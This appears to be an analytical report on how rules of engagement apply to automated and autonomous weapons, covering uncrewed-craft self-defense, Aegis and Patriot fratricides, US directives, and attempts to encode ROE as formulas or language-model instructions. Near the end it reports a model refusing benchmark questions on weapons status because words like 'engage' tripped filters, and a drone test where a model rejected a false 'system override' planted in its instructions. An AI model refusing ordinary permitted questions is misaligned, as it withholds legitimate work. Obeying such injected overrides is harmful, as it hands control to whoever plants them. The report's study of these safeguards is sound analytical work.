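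The calculation also assumes that each test gives independent evidence, which is often wrong. The classifier may have flagged a small plane because an electrical failure had silenced its transponder, and the same failure may have disabled its radio. If 60 percent of the flagged but harmless contacts ignore the query instead of 30 percent, the share of real attackers rises only to about 7 percent.

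Software could help most by giving a person more time to judge whether a contact is hostile. As soon as it flags a contact, it could send a query on every frequency the other crew might be using, then measure whether the contact has begun to turn. A tired officer handling several contacts would take longer to do this. If the alarm were false, the only effect on an innocent pilot would be a radio call.

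### Whether a craft without a crew may defend itself

The US rules give the right of self-defense to people, so an attack on a boat with nobody aboard raises the legal questions of whether its owner may treat the attack like one on a crewed ship and whether the boat may carry out the response itself.

*From technology to law*, a law article, defines a sea drone as a machine with nobody aboard that can operate with limited or no human involvement in its decisions, which covers a wide range of boats. If a person on shore controls the weapons, that person's commander can exercise the right of self-defense much as usual, provided the commander can see enough of the situation. The difficult case is a boat that has lost its link to its operator or was built to decide alone.

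The narrowest view is that only people have a right of self-defense, so an uncrewed boat is property. Nearby crews may defend themselves, and in some countries each other, but the boat may not kill anyone to save itself. Cole and colleagues note that national laws may restrict deadly force in defense of property. A navy from a country with such laws might have to let an attacker sink its boat, unless losing it would endanger people.

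On a broader view, the boat is part of a unit, and defending a unit includes defending its equipment. The American text partly supports this view because a hostile act includes force against "US forces" and against designated property. The Department of Defense also says that foreign forces commit a hostile act if they use force to disrupt the recovery of vital or specified government property at sea. US forces may respond with proportionate measures, but the first steps are to ask the foreign forces to stop, demand the property back and report to higher headquarters.

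The best precedent for defending uncrewed machines may be in space, because satellites generally have no one aboard and US rules already cover their defense. A commander who controls a satellite may always move it, turn it or switch it off to protect it. Beyond that, under the rules, forces should prefer effects that are local, temporary and reversible, and avoid actions that could escalate the conflict. The authority remains with commanders. The same approach would let a drone boat flee or shut down on its own but leave the decision to fire to a person.

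Another dispute is whether an uncrewed boat is legally a ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, which an uncrewed boat lacks. But Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* points to broader definitions. The main treaty on pollution from ships covers vessels "of any type whatsoever", and an Australian registration law covers any kind of vessel that can navigate the high seas. Schmitt and Goddard, who write on the law of unmanned maritime systems, ask whether these craft have sovereign immunity "as vessels or otherwise". Sovereign immunity stops other states from boarding or seizing a government's ships. Even a boat that doesn't count as a ship could have immunity as government property.

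The question became practical in December 2016, when a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. Washington demanded it back, and China returned it within days. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, China and Iran argue that unmanned vessels break maritime law and endanger sailors. The article concedes that remotely piloted boats don't comply with the international rules for preventing collisions, which it says adversaries use to justify seizing them. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects such conflicts with maritime law to make the use of uncrewed craft in the gray zone less predictable.

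States also disagree about how serious an attack must be before the victim may respond with force. The International Court of Justice has held that only the "most grave" uses of force count as an armed attack, which gives a state the right of self-defense. The United States rejects this threshold, according to an article from SPIL Mumbai, a student society for international law. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese think tank SCSPI, objects that a US Navy legal handbook lowers the threshold for using force, and says that Washington should have negotiated such a change with other maritime powers. The court has left open whether the mining of one warship could be enough, but the loss of one drone would be a much weaker case because a drone has no crew aboard.

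Governments have sometimes treated the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then canceled it, saying it might have killed 150 people, which would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

### Whether it should wait for the first shot

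The case for making an uncrewed craft wait before firing is that it can take the first hit without anyone dying. A captain who waits too long may lose sailors. With no crew aboard, there is much less reason to fire early, but the people in the approaching boat are in as much danger as they would be from a crewed ship.

Suppose that firing on a harmless boat would kill 5 people, and that waiting for a hostile one to attack would kill 30 sailors. Counting only these deaths, firing saves lives on average if the chance that the boat is hostile is above 5 in 35, or 14 percent. The contact that ignored a radio query, at 13 percent, falls just short of this, while the one that also ignored a warning is far above it. If the ship has no crew and protects nobody, only certainty would justify firing. The law doesn't permit officers to kill people on a 14 percent chance, since they must believe that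 an attack is imminent. But by this reasoning, an uncrewed craft should need stronger evidence than a crewed one before it fires.

Waiting also has drawbacks. A small uncrewed boat may not survive the first hit, so if the rules require it to wait, it may never fire. An opponent who knew this could destroy such boats one by one at little risk, or tow them away and study their software. And if the boat is guarding a tanker with 25 people aboard, its loss may expose them, so it is partly defending human lives.

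A compromise would let an uncrewed craft defend itself against incoming missiles and other uncrewed craft, because these have nobody aboard, but require a person's approval before it fires at anything that might carry people. The Department of Defense already asks commanders to consider whether an airborne object is an aircraft or a drone before they fire in self-defense. At sea, it can be hard to tell whether a craft is crewed. A fast boat packed with explosives may be steered remotely or by someone aboard, and the two can look the same from a few kilometers away.

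## Which of these limits do automated weapons already apply?

Since the 1980s, some American warships and missile batteries have been able to fire without a human decision about each target. Their software applies limits based on things a computer can measure, such as where a contact is, how fast it is moving and whether it answers an IFF challenge. The crew decides which limits to load and when to turn the automatic mode on and off.

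The best-known examples are Aegis, the combat system on many US and allied warships, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships use as a last defense against missiles. The values crews load into them are secret, but their general designs are public.

### How a commander's limits become settings

Aegis lets a captain choose how much to leave to the computer. In manual operation, people carry out each step from labelling a contact to launching a missile. In semi-automatic operation, the computer prepares the engagement and a person approves the launch. In the most automatic mode, which the navy calls "auto-special", the ship fires at any contact that meets the conditions in force unless someone stops it.

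Patriot also has semi-automatic and automatic modes. Crews have typically used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave little time, and the semi-automatic mode against aircraft. This builds into the machine the usual split in engagement authority, in which the crew can decide to engage missiles but someone higher up decides whether to engage aircraft. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), both Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

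On an Aegis ship, the conditions take the form of "doctrine statements", which link a contact's properties to an action. Some statements assign a label, such as "assumed hostile", and others start an engagement. The crew can prepare several in advance and activate the ones that suit the situation. A separate firing switch blocks every launch until someone turns it.

Suppose a captain expects cruise missiles from the northeast and uses a statement to tell the ship to engage any contact that is within 40 kilometers, between bearings 030 and 090, below 500 meters, faster than 150 meters per second, heading for the ship, and not giving a valid friendly IFF reply. Four contacts then approach on bearing 060, and none gives a friendly reply.

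| Contact | Distance | Height | Speed | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy cruise missile | 20 km | 30 m | 280 m/s | Fires |
| Airliner | 20 km | 3,000 m | 200 m/s | Doesn't fire, because the contact is too high |
| Enemy bomber about to launch a missile | 150 km | 9,000 m | 250 m/s | Doesn't fire, because the contact is too far away and too high |
| Friendly jet with a broken IFF set, returning low | 20 km | 250 m | 180 m/s | Fires |

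The software applied the statement correctly in all four cases, including the one where it killed a friendly pilot. The captain described a cruise missile only by its height, speed and course, and a jet returning to a nearby carrier can fit the same description. Lowering the height limit to 100 meters would spare the jet, but it would also let through any missile that flew a little higher than expected.

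Phalanx has less information to use because it doesn't use IFF. It searches with its own radar and checks whether a contact is approaching, is moving within a set speed range and could hit the ship. If the contact meets all three criteria and the crew has allowed automatic fire, the gun shoots. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released, and a few rounds hit the battleship. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. Both crew members survived.

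Phalanx's short range is its main safeguard. It can hit only what comes within a mile or so, and few innocent aircraft fly that close to a warship at high speed. Aegis and Patriot have much longer ranges, so their crews have to use the systems' settings to protect innocent aircraft.

### What happens to free, tight and hold

A crew can reproduce much of the weapons control status in these settings. The translation loses something each time.

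| Status | Closest setting | What a person still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Engage any contact in the area that gives no friendly reply | Protection for airliners and other neutrals, which the status leaves to the law and the ROE |
| Weapons tight | Engage only if sensors also detect a sign of an enemy, such as a known missile's radar signal | Any part of the hostile criteria that depends on judgment |
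| Weapons hold | Manual operation, or the firing switch off | Self-defense |

The last row reverses the human rule on self-defense. A crew under weapons hold keeps its right of self-defense without needing permission, but a machine with its firing switch off does nothing when a missile arrives unless someone turns the switch on or has already programmed an exception. Programming that exception requires defining in advance what counts as an attack, which is feasible for an incoming missile and much harder for hostile intent.

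Engagement authority doesn't appear in the table because, with these systems, officers mostly exercise it before the fight. An officer who switches on the automatic mode has approved every shot that the active statements allow. If a superior has kept the authority to engage aircraft, the crew must set the machine not to fire at aircraft without approval. That setting protects an aircraft only if the software recognizes it as one.

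### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base. Both crew members died. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet appeared to be heading for the battery.

The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's IFF challenge, probably because its IFF equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about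 a minute to decide. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

The Patriot crew did decide to fire, and the rules for missiles permitted it. A missile heading for the battery is a hostile act, and anyone may shoot it down in self-defense. If the screen had shown an unidentified aircraft, the crew would have faced stricter rules and would probably have had to ask a higher headquarters first. Those safeguards didn't apply because the Tornado was wrongly labeled a missile.

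The same weakness affects any escalation gate that depends on the class of target. Nearly every air defense sensibly has looser rules for missiles than for aircraft, but pilots' safety then depends mostly on correct classification. Adding more approvals for aircraft wouldn't have helped the Tornado's crew, because their plane had been classified as a missile.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the first US policy on autonomous weapons, crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When the false missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. If that account is right, automatic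 mode removed the separation between commit authority and engagement authority, because an order to ready the launchers was enough to make them fire.

The US Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It credited the system with considerable success against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but criticized the poor performance of IFF, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and a largely automatic operating method in which crews were trained to trust the software. That method suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

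With numbers like these, even a rare error matters. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have produced about four false missiles alongside nine real attacks, so nearly a third of the "missiles" it identified would have been coalition aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it.

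### When the crew makes the mistake

Giving people more control doesn't remove the problem. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and another missed the second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with missiles and drones, and the ship's crew mistook the jets for more cruise missiles.

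The navy's investigation, released in December 2025, faulted the captain's decision and found problems with training, teamwork and the ship's identification equipment. The *Gettysburg* carries Aegis, but people made the decision to fire. They mistook friendly aircraft for incoming missiles, much as the Patriot software had in 2003. The error had the same effect in both cases, because a contact labelled as an incoming missile gets far less scrutiny than one labelled as an aircraft.

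CNAS uses such mistakes to argue for more automation. It cites an analysis that traced about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentified targets, and says human operators made most of those errors. Better software could reduce them, particularly in air defense. The argument is reasonable, but people made most of the identifications in that war, so naturally they also made most of the errors. A fair comparison would need error rates for people and machines facing the same targets.

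In their doctrine, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff say that automatic identification systems on aircraft carriers, Aegis ships and Patriot batteries save time and work, but warn that they can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy". The last happens when the software labels an enemy aircraft friendly, because every later rule then protects it.

Automatic identification is arguably a bigger step than automatic fire, because a crew that accepts the machine's labels may approve a shot at something that isn't there, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait did. When the crew identifies contacts itself and only the firing is automatic, people have still decided what each target is.

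### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its limits on time and area are more concrete. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

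A weapon with no working link can't request human input, so it can only end the engagement. This is stricter than the doctrine for a crewed battery that loses contact, under which the commander takes full responsibility and may keep fighting.

The directive requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon, not the machine itself, to apply the ROE. They must also follow the law of war, treaties and weapon safety rules. The controls must clearly show them which actions they perform and which the system performs, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

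Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military fields it. They must repeat the review if a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures. If a weapon is limited to certain classes of target, adding a type of vehicle to its list could therefore require a new review, even though the change may look like a small software update.

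Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx are largely exempt from that senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks under an operator's supervision, provided they select "materiel targets" rather than people. An aircraft apparently counts as a materiel target even with a pilot inside, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon that killed the Tornado's crew. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgment.

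Another exception covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The Pentagon therefore partly accepts automatic defenses on drone boats, as long as an operator supervises them. If a boat loses its link to the operator, nobody is supervising its defenses, and the exception presumably no longer applies.

The directive sets broad standards and a process by which senior officials accept or reject new weapons, including fully autonomous ones. It does not require a person to approve each engagement, as CNAS pointed out about the 2012 version, although people often describe it as requiring a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 revision kept the overall policy and again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. A vague standard can suit both a gun that has two seconds to stop a missile and a bomber that has hours,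 but it gives outsiders little basis for saying that a particular weapon violates it.

### Changes in 2026

The policy is now under review. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires a review every year. The stated purpose is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

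Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former navy pilot, has tried to put the 2023 policy into law through the annual defense bill, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If Congress passed his provision, the defense secretary couldn't drop the requirement for human judgment by reissuing a directive.

Suppliers have less room to add their own limits. In January, Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

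According to a Bloomberg story from June, carried by NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates the action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

In the passages Bloomberg quoted, the doctrine says AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but also tells forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the ROE, whatever automated tools they use. So the revision seems to describe how the military expects to use AI in the future, without changing who may approve a strike today.

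A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with Aegis and Patriot, which can do both in automatic mode. The official may have meant only newer software based on machine learning, but the older systems can also shoot down a pilot by mistake.

### When the chosen area does most of the work

Weapons that search for targets depend much more on the area and time limits their users set than defensive systems do, because defensive systems engage targets that come to them. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting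 Americans* (2026).

An area limit is safest when almost everything inside the area is a legitimate target. CNAS give the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines would know where the mines were.

Moving targets make it harder to keep the search area small. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile flew to where a ship had last been seen, then searched everywhere the ship could have gone since. A ship traveling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. After 40 minutes the radius is 20 nautical miles, and the area is four times as large, at about 1,257 square nautical miles. With an old sighting, the missile might therefore find many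 more ships other than its target.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets, such as missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it, largely because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A data link would have let operators check targets, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

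In Ukraine, both sides have had strong reasons to use drones that don't need the link, because each jams the other's drones. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that around 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets. He said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area.

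If that is accurate, people chose the field and the software chose what to attack there. The drones may have used a target library or other limits that he didn't mention, and a manufacturer has an interest in making his product sound capable. But on his description, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender in that field would have had no protection.

In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage found a commercial Nvidia chip that ran the guidance software and no equipment for remote piloting. Accounts differ on whether the operators or the AI chose the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, and that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Help Net Security's *The world must establish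 red lines for autonomous AI weapons* says that the operators sent the drone toward the area and that the AI reportedly chose the object itself. Both rely on reporting by The New York Times.

The operators set an area and a class of target in one account, and little more than an area in the other. Neither account mentions anything on board that could recognize nearby civilians and call off the attack. There was no link to the drone, so the last chance for a person to consider civilians was before launch, when the operators chose to send an armed drone to a gas station in a city.

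The UN weapons conference in November 2026 agreed no limits on area or time, and only gave its experts longer to work on them.

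## Can rules of engagement be written as code?

Programmers can code the simplest limits in ROE, such as a boundary, a time limit or a list of permitted targets. They can also turn the weapons control statuses free, tight and hold into short formulas. But the formulas need correct inputs, such as how likely a contact is to be hostile, and researchers have mostly assumed correct inputs in their prototypes. Other rules depend on words like "reasonable" and "necessary", which nobody has managed to define for a machine.

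### The case for reusing the existing rules

The most direct proposal came in June 2026 from Will Thibeau, who works on military policy at the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank. In an article that Blaze Media republished, he argues that the United States doesn't need a new framework for autonomous weapons because the weapons control statuses free, tight and hold already provide one. A commander would set a status for each autonomous system. The harder it is to tell targets from everything else in an area, the stricter the status would have to be.

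He expects little civilian traffic and large, unmistakable warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, so he would allow weapons free or weapons tight there. In downtown Tehran, where fighters and civilians use the same streets, he would put the same weapon under weapons hold and require a person to authorize each engagement.

Part of the appeal is accountability. Thibeau calls a status "a decision with a name and an owner", so an investigator could ask who set the status to weapons free and why. Finding the person responsible for an error in an algorithm is much harder. Some critics don't trust commanders with this choice, but Thibeau replies that the country already trusts them with it when the weapons have human crews.

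In an article for the Lieber Institute, Tobias Vestner argues more broadly for using ROE to govern military AI. He thinks the rules for military AI have to include ethical and political limits as well as legal ones, and have to change as an operation develops, and ROE already do both. ROE could state how much human control a system needs in a given situation and name the commander who may change that. They could also require a new legal review if a learning system develops new features.

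In *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), J. F. R. Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defense ministry, argues that the classic system can cope with autonomous weapons, but that states may eventually need to move from operator-oriented rules to weapon-specific ones. Present rules regulate a weapon's use and effects without explaining how to operate it. For example, they may forbid artillery fire that nobody can observe, and leave the gunners to arrange for an observer. A weapon-specific rule might set the area that a missile's seeker may search and when the seeker must switch off.

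Boddens Hosang also notes that drafters don't normally write necessity and proportionality into each rule, because everyone understands that they apply to the whole set. A programmer can't rely on that understanding. In *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol*, Marcinko asks whether autonomous weapons would therefore need ROE separate from those of the soldiers beside them. If they did, a crew and a machine guarding the same airfield could have different permissions to fire at the same aircraft.

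### Free, tight and hold as a formula

Suppose that software gives each contact three probabilities, which add up to 100 percent: that it is hostile (H), neutral (N) or friendly (F). The phrase "positively identified" then needs a number. American doctrine doesn't provide one, so this example uses 95 percent. Three other inputs are either true or false:

- D: there is a valid ground for self-defense.
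- O: someone with authority has ordered an engagement of this contact.
- R: every other limit, including the law, the ROE and the engagement authority, permits the shot.

The weapon may fire if D is true. Otherwise, it may fire only if R is true and the contact passes the test for the current status. The table applies the tests to a contact that the software rates 70 percent hostile, 25 percent neutral and 5 percent friendly, assuming D is false and R is true.

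| Status | Test | Result for this contact |
|---|---|---|
| Free | F is below 95% | May fire, because F is 5% |
| Tight | H is at least 95% | May not fire, because H is 70% |
| Hold | O is true | May not fire without an order |

If the probabilities are accurate and the weapon destroys 100 such contacts under weapons free, it will on average destroy 70 enemies, 25 neutrals and 5 friends. The test for weapons free doesn't use N. A contact rated 1 percent hostile and 99 percent neutral would also pass, and so would one rated 94 percent friendly.

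R is supposed to protect neutrals, but it can protect only those the software identifies as neutral. If the programmer also set the threshold for that identification at 95 percent, a contact with a 25 percent chance of being neutral would get no protection.

The programmer could add a condition that the chance of hitting anyone other than an enemy, N plus F, must not exceed 5 percent. Because the three probabilities add up to 100 percent, this would require H to be at least 95 percent, which makes weapons free the same as weapons tight. A separate cap on N, of perhaps 10 percent, would stop the shot in the example and still keep the two statuses different. It would permit fire at a contact rated 70 percent hostile, 5 percent neutral and 25 percent friendly. A commander might accept that if the friendly pilots, unlike passengers on an airliner, had agreed to the risk and carried equipment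 to identify themselves.

A threshold also implies a judgment about how bad each mistake is. Let H be the probability that the target is an enemy, L the harm from letting an enemy go, and W the harm from shooting the wrong target. Firing reduces the expected harm only if H × L is greater than (1 − H) × W. A threshold of 95 percent therefore implies that W is 19 times L, and a threshold of 70 percent implies that W is only about 2.3 times L. Human crews make this trade-off without stating it, but someone has to enter a number for the machine. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so even with a good threshold, a weapon that has time to look again shouldn't fire just because the score is high enough.

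In the Blaze Media article, Thibeau considers both weapons free and weapons tight defensible in the Taiwan Strait, arguing that telling targets apart there is "nearly trivial". But free would permit firing on the contact in this example, and tight would forbid it. If he is right, almost every enemy warship will score above 95 percent, and tight will permit firing on it. Free adds permission only for contacts that the software can't identify, for which the task isn't trivial. His argument therefore supports tight much better than free.

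He could answer that jamming may prevent a ship from being identified even in a zone with no civilians left. But if the zone really has no civilians, every contact in it is more likely to be hostile, so the software should raise H, and weapons tight may then be enough.

The strait also might not be empty. It is one of the world's busiest shipping routes in peacetime, so Thibeau's example assumes most of that traffic would have left. If China carried troops on civilian ferries, some lawful targets would look the same as ships that nobody may attack.

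Thibeau's version of weapons hold is stricter than the existing one. A crew under weapons hold may still fire in self-defense without asking, but he wants a person to authorize each engagement in Tehran. A machine that kept the self-defense exception would have to judge hostile intent in a crowded street. If the exception were removed for machines, commanders would no longer be using what he calls an "identical framework" for people and machines.

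### Programs that check a robot before it fires

Robotics researchers at Georgia Tech built a program to veto a robot's decision to use force. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, placed it between the software that chooses an action and the equipment that carries it out. It works in five steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
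2. The governor turns the sensor data into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It looks for an obligation, such as a rule that the robot must engage enemy convoys, and blocks the attack if there is none.
5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least other damage, and blocks the attack if the damage would still be too great.

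The design keeps the prohibitions from the law of war in a permanent store protected by two keys, and each mission's rules of engagement in a temporary store.

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The controller ordered an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

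The first result looks humane, but it depended on the funeral being held in a cemetery. In an open field, that prohibition would not have applied, and the governor would have needed another rule to protect any mourners who weren't soldiers.

The second result depended on a table that rates a target's importance from 1 to 5 and sets the collateral damage allowed at each level, from none at level 1 to "high" at level 5. The values were hypothetical. To write a real table, someone would have to decide in advance how many lives each kind of target was worth. Under the principle of proportionality, a commander must make that judgment in each case.

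The fourth step also changes the nature of ROE. Most measures permit a force to do something without requiring it, so a captain with permission to fire can still decide not to. The governor lets an attack proceed only if a rule requires the robot to make it. A robot could still hold fire if its control software didn't propose the attack, but in the demonstrations the software proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

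Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification is a major assumption of their work. Their design compares the certainty of each identification with a threshold that people set before the mission, like the 95 percent in the example above. If the robot mistakes a school bus for an army truck with certainty above that threshold, the governor will check the bus against the rules for army trucks.

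Researchers linked to the Naval Postgraduate School in California and the defense company Raytheon focus on checking the mission plan before launch. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a chart of goals, each of which can end in success, failure or a "constraint". A constraint means the vehicle has detected that continuing would break an ethical rule. A boat searching for mines might go on to the next area after a success, return home after a failure, and call its commander if it meets a constraint.

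Logic software then checks the paths through the chart using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of vehicles, goals and constraints. The software can prove that no path leads a vehicle to break a constraint, and that at least one path might complete the mission. A planner who forgot to plan for a lost vehicle or a failed search could find the gap before the mission began. Planners can also add a constraint that requires the vehicle to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

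The method grew out of years of experiments with robots, including sea trials of two underwater vehicles. Those trials are good evidence that people can give a robot a structured mission, but not that it can choose targets lawfully. The proof relies on an entry in the ontology stating that the vehicle can recognize an approaching breach. If someone makes that entry for a boat with a poor camera, the proof still succeeds. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability.

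The logic language lets two names refer to the same thing, so it may treat two vessels in the plan as one. The researchers were looking for a replacement.

Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers tried to encode the law of targeting more directly in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023). They worked out which legal tests a device would have to apply and which variables those tests would need, such as expected military advantage and expected civilian harm. They then described the structure of a hypothetical system that could apply the tests, but they didn't provide a way to measure expected advantage or harm in a real battle.

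*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the newest design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The design is mainly for AI agents in business and government, but the paper includes a section on defense. A military planner would write a mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can test. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. An officer's approval would put the plan into force and record who set its limits.

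A separate component would check each act before the machine carried it out, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. For selected types of engagement, several officers' systems would all have to approve, so an enemy who took over one system couldn't authorize an attack.

The example is a fictional exercise in which an uncrewed search-and-rescue aircraft flies in the mountains. An onboard chip blocks any maneuver outside the mission plan, even without a radio link. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list a threat model and tests among the open questions. They also want to turn the commander's intent into clauses, which is much more ambitious than encoding a flight boundary. An order to cut off the enemy's supplies without turning the local town against the army contains no condition that a chip could check.

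### Language models with written rules

A language model can read ROE in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate each rule into logic first. In recent tests, models have done better at answering questions about the rules than at choosing lawful targets.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents about the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Their average scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent. The leading models did well on weapons control status, but one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the weaker LLaMA 3 8B refused some of those questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters.

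These scores show that the models can answer many questions about doctrine correctly, but not that a model would follow the doctrine when acting. The published examples have only three answers each, so random guessing would get a third of them right, and in one example the correct answer is plainly more cautious than the others. Many of the models were small or already out of date, so newer ones would probably score higher. But even a score of 95 percent means one wrong answer in 20, in a test with no jamming and no enemy trying to deceive the model.

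*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested how language models behave in simulated conflicts, and every model chose some civilian targets. A model with explicit ROE in its instructions might do better. Still, a good score on a written test is weak evidence that a model will choose lawful targets.

Written instructions have problems too. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten ROE for a language model that directs machines at a checkpoint. A second model checks its decisions. The rules are short and sensible. For example, the first model may not use violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and must keep to defensive monitoring if the intent is unclear.

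Suppose a driver accelerates toward the checkpoint while civilians are waiting beside it, and the sensors somehow confirm that he is attacking. The first rule no longer forbids force, but the third still requires an attempt at de-escalation, without the usual exception for lack of time. The eighth limits the machines to observing and reporting if civilians may be present. None of the ten rules contains an exception for self-defense, so, read literally, they would allow the machines only to observe and report the attack.

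Each rule also has a priority. The first and third are "critical", but the eighth is only "high", so a model might ignore the eighth and use force beside the civilians. A human guard would probably look for a response between these two, such as shouting to the civilians and firing at the engine.

Tests on real drones suggest that it is safer to have a language model choose commands and the control software enforce limits on them. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), language models flew drones on harmless tasks, such as rolling a die and moving one meter in the direction it gave. During one flight, a geofence, a boundary in the control software, rejected a model's command, and the model corrected itself in one turn. In another test, the model refused to obey a false "system override" in its instructions, and the drone never prepared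 to take off.

The drone stayed safe in both tests, but in the second its safety depended on the model recognizing a trick. The geofence would have rejected a command to leave the area even if the trick had fooled the model.

### Why following a rule takes more than a checklist

Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy argues that people underestimate how hard it is to follow the law because they do it so easily. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) identifies three difficulties for a machine.

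Some rules give a specific instruction for a specific condition, as a line of computer code does. Others, such as a duty to treat people with respect, are abstract and apply in many different situations. The laws of war include both kinds, and many rules that fall in between.

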